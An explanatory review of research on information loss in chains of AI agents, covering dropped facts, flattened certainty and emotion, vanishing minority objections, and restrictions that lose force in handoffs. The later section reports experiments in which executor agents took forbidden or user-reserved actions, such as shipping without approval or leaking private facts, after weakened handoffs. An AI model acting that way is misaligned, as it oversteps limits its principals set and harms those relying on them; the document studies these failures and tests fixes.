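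Testing only one relay can also lead someone to choose the wrong model for a chain. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine relays Llama's were much less toxic.

### Facts after 100 relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran longer chains and looked at what the texts said. Each relay was a fresh call to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash at a temperature of 1, with the previous version and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." Each source text went through 100 separate chains of 100 relays. At the end of each chain, one more call rewrote the last version for a human reader.

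They used this design in five studies. Two followed texts that presented several competing viewpoints, and those texts had lost much of their content by the end. The other three tracked facts, certainty and emotion.

To measure how many facts survived, the researchers wrote a 195-word news article about a city that plans to renovate three libraries, and listed 26 elements in it. After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 of the 26 elements (34%) were left. Most of the loss happened within the first 20 relays, and the number hardly changed after that. Rewriting the text for a human reader restored none of the lost elements.

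| Kind of element | Left after 100 relays | Relays until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the city | 100% | over 100 |
| Name of the organization | 50% | over 100 |
| Dates, vote count, names of people | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Hedges, officials' claims | under 25% | 1 |

Williamson's formula, fitted to the loss over the first 20 relays, predicts less than one surviving element by relay 100. It fails here because some elements disappear almost at once, while others can survive for a very long time.

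The list contains only two hedges, two quotations and one city, all from a single article. Running the chain 100 times shows how much the model's output varies by chance, but not whether a different article would lose the same things.

The texts shrank to about 50 words, while their embedding similarity to the original fell only to 0.78. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain deletes information without replacing it, but their own examples suggest that it does both. The original article, about a library project, mentions a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. In the final version they print, the library project itself faces possible overruns "of up to 40%". A check for the figure alone would count it as kept. The final version also dates the library project's start to January 2024, although the article gave no year.

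In another example, a plain five-sentence post announces that the writer is moving to Seattle for a new job and that their last day at the old one is March 15. The final version gives March 15 as the start date and adds that the person is looking for housing in one of three named areas and insists on being close to the light rail. These are single examples, and the last rewrite may have added some of the details, so they don't show how often a chain invents things, but they are a reason not to find a similarity of 0.78 very reassuring.

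### Certainty moves toward the middle

To study certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "merely hypothetical" to "mathematical fact". They scored how assertive each version was, from 0 to 10. The original texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten averages were close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The assertive texts still scored slightly higher than the hedged ones, at 4.54 compared with 4.29.

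The most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average, and the most hedged ones gained 1.70. Ghafouri and Ferrara see this as a sign that the model penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution. But the assertive texts started further from 4.4, so an equally strong pull toward 4.4 from both sides would give much the same result.

Texts that end up sounding equally certain can still disagree. After 100 relays, one of the most assertive texts had become a plain statement that people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight. One of the most hedged texts had originally called the whole connection speculative, but its final version said that sweeteners "may not be as effective as many hope", which turned the uncertainty into mild evidence against them.

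The sweetener chains made overconfident texts more cautious, whereas the library chains dropped hedges almost immediately. This is probably because the sweetener texts contained little besides expressions of certainty, some of them absurd. In the library article, a hedge was a minor detail among names and figures, as it usually is in a work email. If an engineer writes "can probably ship" in an email, the "probably" is therefore likely to be lost. In Du and colleagues' medical summaries, too, far more findings became plain statements than became less certain.

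### Emotion and the last step

To study emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara used social media posts about the same move to Seattle. One set had five levels of emotional intensity, from flat to frantic. A model rated the posts' intensity from 1 to 7, and the ratings fell at all five levels. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below a mildly emotional post that fell from 3.16 to 1.83, so a reader at the end of the chain could no longer rank the writers by how strongly they felt.

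In the other set, each post expressed one of five emotions. The table shows how often a model still recognized the original one:

| Original emotion | After 10 relays | After 100 relays | Then rewritten for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

The 96% for anxiety is consistent with the loss of intensity, because the model that judged the posts had to choose one of the five emotions, with no "neutral" option. A post with only a trace of worry would still count as anxious.

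The last column matters most for an office. One call that addressed a human reader changed the anxious posts far more than 100 relays between AI agents did, turning 55% of them into hopeful ones. The paper gives two different scores for the anxious posts after relay 100 (2.05 and 2.55, where 4 is neutral). Both are negative, while the posts rewritten for a human reader scored 5.14, well above neutral. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the model treats being positive as part of being helpful to people.

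The paper doesn't report testing the same instruction on the original posts, though that experiment would be easy to run. If the instruction does as much damage there, the number of relays doesn't matter, and a single summary could make a worried email sound hopeful. If the effect depends on 100 earlier relays having weakened the worry, the risk to an office is smaller.

### Translation and rephrasing

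Mohamed and colleagues asked models to translate a text into another language and back, up to 100 times, while preserving its full meaning. This is a much stricter requirement than selecting the important parts. Each round trip is at least two relays. They mostly used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on 150 texts from each of three collections.

On news articles, both models lost factual accuracy about five times as fast through Thai as through French. In the hardest test, the two models took turns at random and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German. After ten rounds, the original supported only about 5% of the statements in the text, and after 100 rounds it supported 4%. This curve also flattens, but only because almost no accurate statements were left to lose.

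When models repeatedly rephrased the texts in English, using 30 news articles, factual accuracy also declined, more steadily, and was still falling at round 100. Mixing Llama and Mistral made it fall faster than using either alone, and adding Google's Gemma 2 made it fall faster still. Mixing models had less consistent effects in translation. A mix of Llama and Mistral did better than Mistral alone when translating through Thai, and adding Gemma to a chain through French and Thai slowed the loss slightly. Using models from several vendors therefore doesn't reliably cancel out their errors.

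Temperature had a clearer effect. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. At 1, the highest setting tested, it kept falling. One article reported that two football associations were fined after the booing of their national anthems. After 100 rounds near zero, the text still mentioned the booing. At 0.5 the anthems had been "insulted", at 0.75 they had been "deemed offensive", and at 1 the text mentioned only "incidents".

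The theory of Markov processes suggests why. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same output every time it gets the same input. Once a text comes back from French unchanged, it will come back unchanged in the next round too, so the chain has reached a fixed point. At a higher temperature, each round may pick a slightly different word, and the next round has no record of the change.

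The model also preserved more of the facts as the prompt got stricter. Mohamed and colleagues compared a bare request to translate, their standard prompt, and a longer one that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details.

### From 100 relays to five

Ghafouri and Ferrara's 34% figure depends on the instruction they used. Each relay had to pick the important parts of a text that earlier relays had already reduced to its important parts. They tested only one model, one instruction and one temperature, which they list among the study's limitations.

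*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits experiments that use language models to simulate societies. It includes a rerun of an earlier telephone game in which GPT-3.5 passed 20 texts through 15 relays, with five runs per text. The original prompt told each relay to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, similarity to the source fell faster, by about 0.011 more per relay on a scale where 1 means identical. That adds up to only about 0.05 over five relays, but a similarity score can miss important changes.

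In a third version, the prompt asked the AI to relay messages "as inaccurately as possible". These chains did not differ significantly from chains with no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079). This doesn't show that the two were equally bad, because 100 chains per version may be too few to detect a difference.

The audit treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw because it hides what the model would do unprompted, but the instruction is a useful control for someone who runs a chain. It may not work for every task. Asking for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries, perhaps because a relay can be accurate by copying the whole message, while a summarizer has to decide what to cut.

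Zeng provides the best evidence on short chains. When a strong model had to pass on a complete work handoff, at least 97.3% of the handoff's twelve facts, which included names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, remained after six relays in all five message formats. Requiring each relay to first identify the most urgent element changed this by less than 2 percentage points. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61% to 82% of the facts. Zeng concludes that a chain of text messages collapses only if a relay is weak or has to transform the content.

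Office chains do transform the content. The AI writer expands the engineer's bullets, the AI summarizer cuts the thread to two sentences, and the assistant cuts those to one line. In Aira and BuzzStream's test, Gmail's summaries averaged 29 words, fewer than the library article still had after 100 relays. The number of relays is a poor guide to how much a chain loses, because one summary with a tight length limit can remove more than dozens of relays that have room to copy the text.

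An office chain also may not settle on a stable version, because its relays do different tasks. An attractor depends on every relay changing the message in the same direction, but an AI writer tends to make a message longer and a summarizer makes it shorter. Some relays also use more than the previous version. A thread summarizer can read the colleagues' replies, which may repeat a condition or add evidence. The weekly report in the engineer's chain is closest to the laboratory setup, because the assistant works only from the summary.

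The early part of Ghafouri and Ferrara's curves is still a rough guide to what to expect after two to five relays under an instruction to select. Half of the hedges were gone after one relay, and half of the quotations and percentages within three. It took at least seven relays to lose half of the dates and people's names. In a short office chain, the message will probably keep the date and the customer's name but lose hedges such as "probably".

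Certainty and emotion have no such early curve, because Ghafouri and Ferrara scored those texts at the start and then not again until relay 10. By then hope and disgust had mostly disappeared, but nobody knows whether that took one relay or nine. It is also unclear how quickly the range of certainty narrowed. Three relays would narrow it by about 6% if it narrowed at a constant rate over all 100 relays, but by almost half if it had already reached its final width by relay 10. Ghafouri and Ferrara saved every version, so scoring the first few would show how quickly both changes happened in their texts.

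## How dissent and minority views disappear

A reader may need to know what problem an objection raises, who raised it, that this person opposes the plan, and how many people agree. A summary can keep some of these details and lose others.

Suppose that eight people at the pump manufacturer meet to decide whether to buy seals from a cheaper supplier. Five are in favor, and they keep coming back to the price. Near the end Dana, who runs field service, says, "I'm against this. They've never delivered more than 2,000 seals a month, and we need 5,000." Two colleagues say they agree, nobody answers, and the meeting moves on. An accurate summary takes one sentence:

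> Five of the eight supported the switch; Dana and two others opposed it because the supplier has never delivered the 5,000 seals a month the company needs.

That is 27 words, about the length of an average Gmail summary. Here are four ways to get it wrong:

| Loss | Summary | What the reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| No objection | "The team agreed to switch to the cheaper seal supplier." | That anyone disagreed |
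| No author | "The team favored the switch by five to three, despite doubts that the supplier can deliver 5,000 seals a month." | Whom to ask, and that the doubts come from the head of field service |
| Neutral consideration | "Key considerations in choosing a seal supplier are price and capacity." | That three people oppose the switch |
| Wrong level of support | "Everyone supported the switch except Dana, who doubts that the supplier can deliver 5,000 seals a month." | That two others agree with Dana |

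Checking only whether the summary mentions the supplier's capacity would miss three of these losses, so a checklist needs separate lines for the problem, the author, the opposition and the number of people. Opposition rewritten as a neutral consideration is probably the hardest loss to notice, because the sentence is true and sounds balanced.

### Why summarizers favor what people repeat

Safahi (2026) argues in *The Summary Drops the Dissent* that summaries keep what many people said and cut what one person said once. In the supplier meeting, the price might come up a dozen times and the capacity once. The essay draws on experience of meetings and has no measurements, but researchers describe the same problem. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) write in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that many systems for summarizing opinions rely on how often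 an opinion occurs, which favors the majority.

Dissent may also disappear because of its timing, since people often object late, after hearing the whole plan. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that a summary of a debate may underrepresent some speakers because of when they spoke.

Safahi finds that AI tools usually answer well when asked who disagreed and what they said. If so, the summarizer can identify an objection but leaves it out of the summary. Asking only helps while the tool still has access to the transcript.

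### A thousand opinions in one summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well AI summaries cover unusual opinions. For each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, 300 people in the US wrote their opinion. Eighteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well an AI summary represented them. A small judge model trained on these ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion.

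To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways:

- *Self-reported*: people who answered yes when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US.
- *Outliers*: the 10% of opinions whose embeddings were most isolated, compared with other opinions on the same side or the same topic.

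An outlier can agree with the majority for an unusual reason. One participant, for example, liked the tariffs because they restart conversations about race.

Both groups scored lower than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for self-reported minorities was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For outliers, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The researchers also looked for outliers among the original 300 opinions on each of the ten questions, where the gap averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of 0.001.

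These gaps are consistent but small. The 1-to-5 human ratings span only the middle half of the 0-to-1 scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and 0.036 is about 0.3. But the average gap can be small even when a few opinions are missing entirely.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the summaries. The judge's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.5, and the judge may give low scores to unusual opinions because few of them appeared in its training data. The comparison with random groups doesn't rule this out.

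The two minorities overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who reported being in the minority held fairly common opinions but sounded unsure or isolated, like the person who wrote that "more data is needed" on tariffs. Neither definition picks out people who, like Dana, openly oppose what most of the group wants. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference for the two models the researchers checked, so timing may matter less in a list of separate opinions than in a meeting.

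### Viewpoints that become frameworks

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that objections were restated as considerations in their relay chains. Their source text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data. It introduced them with phrases such as "One perspective emphasizes" and ended by acknowledging that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 relays, an average of 0.91 views out of three remained, and only 59% of the texts acknowledged any trade-offs. Most of the views disappeared within the first 20 relays.

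A model also rated each text from 1 (it presents views that people hold) to 5 (it presents an analytical framework). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The final ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88, which is close to the largest possible for that average, so most chains must have ended near one extreme or the other. In some, the disagreement was still recognizable, while others had turned it into something more like a guide to managing data. The texts contained nearly three times as much instructional language (such as "ensure" and "prioritize") as the original, but they rarely argued for one of the three views.

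A view counted as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so a good paraphrase could count as a loss. The source text contained no names, so it can't show how long a name like Dana's would stay attached to an objection. But in the library article, officials' claims disappeared faster than people's names, so a chain can keep an objector's name after losing the objection.

### Weak arguments next to strong ones

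Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested which arguments survive when a text contains several. Each text was about whether to allow apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes or whether a university should host a controversial speaker. It gave one strong and one weak argument for each side, with "strong" meaning that the argument readily comes to people's minds and persuades them. In the case for apartments, for example, the strong argument was about housing costs and the weak one was about lower vehicle emissions.

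After 100 relays, the texts still contained 25% of the key ideas from strong arguments and 14% of those from weak ones. Key ideas from arguments in favor and against survived at about the same rate (19% and 20%). Arguments against the campus speaker had a tiny advantage, but the housing arguments showed no such difference, so the chains had no consistent political lean.

The researchers then sent each argument through a chain by itself. Compared with these solo runs, weak arguments lost 15 percentage points when they shared a text with other arguments, and strong ones lost 3. The emissions argument fell from 34% to 14%, while the free speech argument rose from 18% to 27%. With only eight arguments, however, the difference between weak and strong arguments' losses was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Length may explain part of the loss, because a text with four arguments has less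 room for each once the relays have shortened it.

An argument that is weak in this sense can still be a good one. Ghafouri and Ferrara expected the weak arguments about the campus speaker to matter more to education professionals than to the general public. Specialists' objections may be especially likely to be lost for the same reason. Anyone in the supplier meeting can see the point of a lower price, but only someone like Dana would know how many seals the company needs each month.

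### An AI mediator that took up criticism

The strongest evidence that AI can preserve minority views comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes joint statements for groups whose members disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with more than 5,700 people in the UK, usually in groups of about five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

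1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves.
5. The members criticize the winning statement in private, and the system uses their critiques to write and select a new one.

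To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used embeddings to place each text on a line between disagreeing and agreeing with a proposition. They then estimated the weight *w* in

position of the statement = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. On a line with the minority at 0 and the majority at 10, the statement moved from 7.1 to 6.4. The measure is rough, since an opinion's position on the line correlated with its author's own rating at only 0.64. But people also preferred the revised statements, by about two to one.

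The design's differences from an ordinary summarizer probably helped the minority. Every member writes one opinion, so nobody gains influence by repeating a point. A draft that ignores two of the five members will do badly in those two members' predicted rankings. Members also see the statement and can object before it is final, whereas Dana may never see the summary that the manager reads.

The critique process may matter more than whether an AI writes the statements. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority's view. But the human mediators received no critiques, so the comparison doesn't cover the critique step, which gave the minority more weight. Even with the machine, the majority grew in more of the discussions (29% to 32%) than the minority did (20% to 26%).

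A joint statement also doesn't record who objected, and a weight of 0.36 can make a 29% minority seem larger than it is. Some critics reject consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. Tessler and Bakker's team respond that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement would be useful to someone who has to decide, while one limited to common ground would leave out Dana's objection.

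Nobody knows how well this works for large groups. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), warns that it might produce bland statements. The paper suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in two further rounds, which makes a chain of three relays. If one person at every table holds a view, 100 people support it, but it could disappear at all 100 tables in the first round. Unlike readers of most office summaries, participants could at least inspect the statements from every round.

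### Counting opinions before writing

Another approach is to work out what the group thinks before a model writes the summary. Aghaebe and colleagues tried this with film reviews. A model recorded whether each critic liked or disliked aspects such as the plot and the pacing. A program then looked for the description of the film that conflicted least with the critics' opinions. Finally, a language model turned this description into a summary.

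GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the summaries showed disagreement. A small Llama model scored 1.2 when given all the reviews to combine by itself and 6.4 with the new method. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 with the method, so it seems most useful for weaker models.

The rule for combining opinions determines what happens to a minority view. Suppose seven critics like the plot and three don't. If a summarizer minimizes the total number of conflicts with the critics, it chooses "good plot" and omits the minority view. If it minimizes the largest conflict with any one critic, "good" and "bad" are tied. Averaging them gives "mixed", but a split of five to five would also give "mixed", so the reader can't tell how many critics disliked the plot.

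No single definition of fairness settles how much space a summary should give a rare opinion. *WARP* (2026), a project on summarizing what a population thinks, has one scoring instruction that favors answers that include rare opinions, even if these get more space than their support would justify. Someone who wants to know how common each opinion is would need a summary that gives each one space in proportion to its support. Stating the numbers, as in "five of the eight", lets a summary include a rare opinion without exaggerating its support.

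### When AI raises the objection

Employees who are afraid to object could let an AI system do it for them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 Korean participants in groups of four. Three members of each group played seniors, and the fourth played a junior whose bonus depended on the seniors. The instructions steered the seniors toward a cautious choice and the junior toward a bolder one.

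Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the 24 groups, the AI posted only counterarguments it had generated itself. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that juniors who could send messages privately through an AI participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. According to Lee and Lee, the seniors discounted these messages because they seemed to come from an AI, and the juniors felt ignored. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalized. But about 80% of all decisions matched what the seniors preferred, and neither kind of AI was enough to change that. Each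 AI condition had only 12 juniors, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

An employee who uses AI only to word an objection still has to sign it, so the risk of speaking up remains. Heavy use of AI can also make the sender seem less sincere. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) cites a survey of 500 US workers in which employees spoke up more when their organization listened, not when its AI improved. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), participants expected that ordinary disagreement might come to feel rude as AI becomes more agreeable. If they are right, people may ask AI to soften their objections further, making them even easier for a summarizer to miss.

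### When a summary should leave a view out

Safahi acknowledges that most things one person says once in a meeting aren't worth keeping. A summary can usually omit an objection if the objector has withdrawn it or it concerns a different decision. Few readers of a report on how AI has changed people's lives need to know that one participant in the deliberation study uses AI to ferment kombucha. It can also be right to omit an objector's name if the objector has asked for that.

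The choice also depends on what the reader wants to know. "The team favored the switch" accurately reports what most of the team thinks. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether to switch, because the number of supporters is a weak measure of how strong the evidence is. Five people who have all seen the same price quote provide one piece of evidence between them, and Dana provides a different one.

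Suppose the director thinks Dana has only a 20% chance of being right. A shortage of seals would cost $500,000, and a trial order that would reveal the problem in time costs $20,000. Without the trial, the expected loss is 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000, five times the cost of the trial. The director should order the trial even though Dana is probably wrong. But a director who reads only that the team favored the switch has no reason to consider a trial.

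The objection remains useful after the decision. If the deliveries do fall short, a record of the objection shows that the company could have foreseen the problem, and who did. Safahi points out that without that record, the decision looks unanimous and the failure unforeseeable, and the person who objected learns that speaking up made no difference.

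## How requirements and restrictions lose force between AI agents

A director can weigh an objection like Dana's against the lower price and go ahead anyway, but a binding condition must be met or waived. "Do not ship until the hot test is repeated", from the message about the pump, rules out shipping until someone repeats the test or Omar approves an exception.

A handoff can mention such a condition and still remove its force. Suppose one AI agent writes to the next, "We still have to repeat the hot test, but this is a formality and should not hold up the order." Someone checking only whether the handoff mentions the test would count the requirement as preserved, yet the next agent now has permission to ship. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), a position paper, calls this *constraint drift*, meaning that the condition may still appear in the text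 but no longer governs the action. This is especially risky when the next agent can send, pay or delete something as soon as it reads the handoff.

### A reviewer, a handoff and an executor

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. In each one, something still blocked the requested action.

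1. A reviewer with access to the full policy identifies the obstacle.
2. A model writes a handoff, such as a summary, a plan or a note.
3. An executor chooses an action from a short list. It sees the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy.

In one example, the task was to share a redacted vendor summary outside the company before a deadline, but the security team had not approved it. The reviewer flagged this, but the handoff called the approval "a formality that will be completed after". The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

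Sun and colleagues describe a restriction by four fields, shown here for the pump:

- *stop status*: do not ship
- *prerequisite*: a repeat of the hot test
- *responsible person*: Omar, who can approve an exception
- *fallback*: what the agent may do in the meantime, such as asking Omar

The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model setups. The reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle in every run, so any failure came later. A program counted a restriction as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or dropped information needed to act on it.

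| What happened to the restriction in the handoff | Weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Surrounded by repeated claims that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Set beside a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
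| Compressed in a format that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0% |

For the 97.2% figure, a single model call simulated all the steps and wrote the final handoff, so the figure doesn't measure loss across several separate relays. Many of the other conditions also included a source of pressure, such as a deadline, so the table shows how restrictions can lose force under pressure, not how often they do in ordinary handoffs. In a smaller comparison with 48 runs per condition, a light one-step summary weakened 25% of restrictions.

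### Safe outcomes after damaged handoffs

After compression over several steps, the stop status was missing or weakened in 86% of handoffs, but only 32% led to a forbidden action. The executor still chose a permitted action in the other 68% of runs, partly because a handoff can lose the name of the person who can give approval and still include the instruction to stop. Models can also be cautious without being told to.

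Leaving the approval to the next agent damaged fewer handoffs but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions, possibly because such a handoff can make the matter look settled. In one example, an old memory note came to look like authorization.

Someone who checked only the agents' actions would therefore rate the light summary as perfect, even though it weakened a quarter of the restrictions. The damage may show up only when a less cautious agent reads a similar handoff.

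*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an example of this in 600 invented office tasks. Each user reserved certain actions, for instance by asking the agents to prepare payments but issue none without approval. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played every role, the restriction had weakened or disappeared by the time it reached the acting agent in 44.7% of runs. All-Sol teams with a supervisor still took a reserved action in just 1.0% of tasks. When Sol supervised and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, this rose to 24.9%. All-Nano teams averaged about 9%, so the mixed team did worse than a team of either model alone. A company that tested only the strong model and then switched to cheaper workers would miss this increase.

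An agent can also break a restriction that reaches it intact. In the deepest hierarchy, teams of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but an AI judge found a weakened or missing restriction in only 1.3%. The judge misses some losses, but far too few to explain the gap. Checking only the handoffs or only the actions is therefore not enough.

### What repairs a restriction

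Sun and colleagues generated new handoffs and restored one field at a time, with 64 runs for each version:

| Restored in the handoff | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% |
| Responsible person | 21.9% |
| Fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop label | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Stating the prerequisite hardly helped, because an executor can be told that approval is missing without being told to wait. The stop label alone prevented every forbidden action, but 73.4% of the handoffs with only that label still counted as weakened. An agent that is told to stop, but not who can lift the restriction, may be unable to continue.

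The team then gave each of the 64 unrepaired handoffs to two executor setups, for 128 runs per version. Inserting all four fields raised the share of runs in which the executor recognized the restriction from 6.2% to 99.2% and cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Without the stop label, recognition was only 40.6%, and forbidden actions occurred in 7.0% of runs. When any one of the other fields was left out instead, recognition stayed above 90% and there were no forbidden actions. The 7.0% is low partly because the repair still named the forbidden action and replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe fallback.

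Part of the stop label's effect may also come from the executor's instructions. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker, and not to stop because of caveats. An executor without these instructions might treat a caveat more carefully.

Another remedy is to leave the handoff as it is and tell the executor to check for authorization before acting. A mild version of this instruction reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a strict one reduced them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged, so any agent that read one without the instruction would be unprotected. Xu and colleagues instead used a separate program to check each action against the user's original request, which no handoff could alter. This reduced reserved actions in every model setup they tested.

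How much gets lost varies greatly by model. Across all conditions in the main experiment, the share of weakened restrictions ranged from 16% for one Qwen model to 70% for one version of DeepSeek. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, found an even larger difference in simulated bank checks for money laundering, where a coordinating agent delegated work to others. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, lost 22 of 26 facts that mattered under the bank's policy, while gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18.

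In the bank checks, the agents failed to investigate a customer's hidden owner because a warning sign had been lost, and they escalated a harmless case because the evidence clearing the customer had been lost. A chain can therefore be too strict if it loses the information that someone has met a condition.

### Facts that arrive without their rules

A restriction can also apply to information. An assistant may know that someone is seeing an immigration lawyer at 2 pm, but be allowed to tell the meeting coordinator only that the time is taken. If the handoff includes the appointment but not the rule, the next agent has no reason to keep it private.

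In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 short scenarios of this kind in fields such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. An AI judge scored how well the handoff preserved the facts needed for the task and the notes about how to use information. It gave each item 1 if intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if missing.

| Model | Notes, ordinary handoffs | Notes, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
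|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The original conversations averaged 29 words, so the limit left room for most of the content. The models still dropped many of the notes but almost none of the facts.

However, the title overstates the loss of actual rules. The notes also included hedges and remarks about the source of information, such as "Alex told me this privately", which scored lowest. Under the 25-word limit, GPT-5-mini scored 0.81 for rules about the audience and 0.87 for warnings not to disclose something, but only 0.29 for remarks about who owned the information.

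The team also tested how the wording of a rule affects what happens next. They gave an agent the same private fact with different rules attached and asked it to write for someone who should not learn the fact. The table shows how many of 48 outputs revealed it, including in paraphrase:

| Rule in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| "Use discretion" | 44 | 36 | 31 |
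| "Please consider not disclosing" | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| The fact is confidential | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Do not disclose the fact | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The instruction "use discretion" did little because it doesn't specify what to withhold or from whom. Even a polite request worked much better when it mentioned disclosure. A summarizer that shortens "do not tell the coordinator about the appointment" to "sensitive, use discretion" therefore removes most of the protection.

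Telling the summarizer to preserve such rules did not reduce leaks. With GPT-5-mini, 10 of 48 outputs leaked with that instruction and 8 of 48 without it. Labeling each fact with a list of who may see it did reduce leaks. With correct lists, prepared by hand by the researchers, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 outputs each, and Qwen leaked 4 times. When 30% of the list entries were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked 11 times and DeepSeek 15 times. Stating the rule in an explicit sentence worked about as well as a correct list, so the format may matter less than whether the rule is clear and correct.

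Leak rates could also be misleading in longer chains. When each agent recalled only part of its memory, more of the notes disappeared over three handoffs, but leaks sometimes became rarer because the private fact had disappeared too.

All 36 scenarios and their audiences are artificial. Wang, Goyal and colleagues repeated the handoff test on 493 agent records from another research collection. Ordinary summaries scored 0.47 for the rules and 0.99 for the facts. The rules in that collection are social norms attached to each record, and they may not always be written out in the record itself, so the method may partly explain the loss of rules.

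### Different cases that come out sounding alike

A reviewer can also obscure a restriction by describing every problem in the same tone. If "we have no approval" and "the formatting is inconsistent" both become "some concerns remain", the executor can't tell that the missing approval should stop it.

*Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) studied a related effect in fact-checking. A Collector wrote a neutral report on a political claim, an Evaluator turned the report into a critical assessment, and a Decider rated the claim's truth from the assessment alone. The test used 50 claims, ten for each of five ratings. With gpt-4.1-mini, the Decider rated 90% of the claims "half-true" or "barely-true" and none "mostly-true", although ten deserved that rating. A single model spread its ratings more widely.

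Fernandez converted the text of 500 claims into embeddings at each step to find where the differences disappeared. Averaging the embeddings for each true rating gives one point per rating, and the average distance between these points measures how distinct the groups are. This distance was 0.1480 for the original claims, 0.1484 after the Collector and 0.1328 after the Evaluator, which is 10.3% lower than for the original claims. The same evaluation instruction reduced the distance by 28.2% for movie reviews and 9.1% for invented emergency-room cases.

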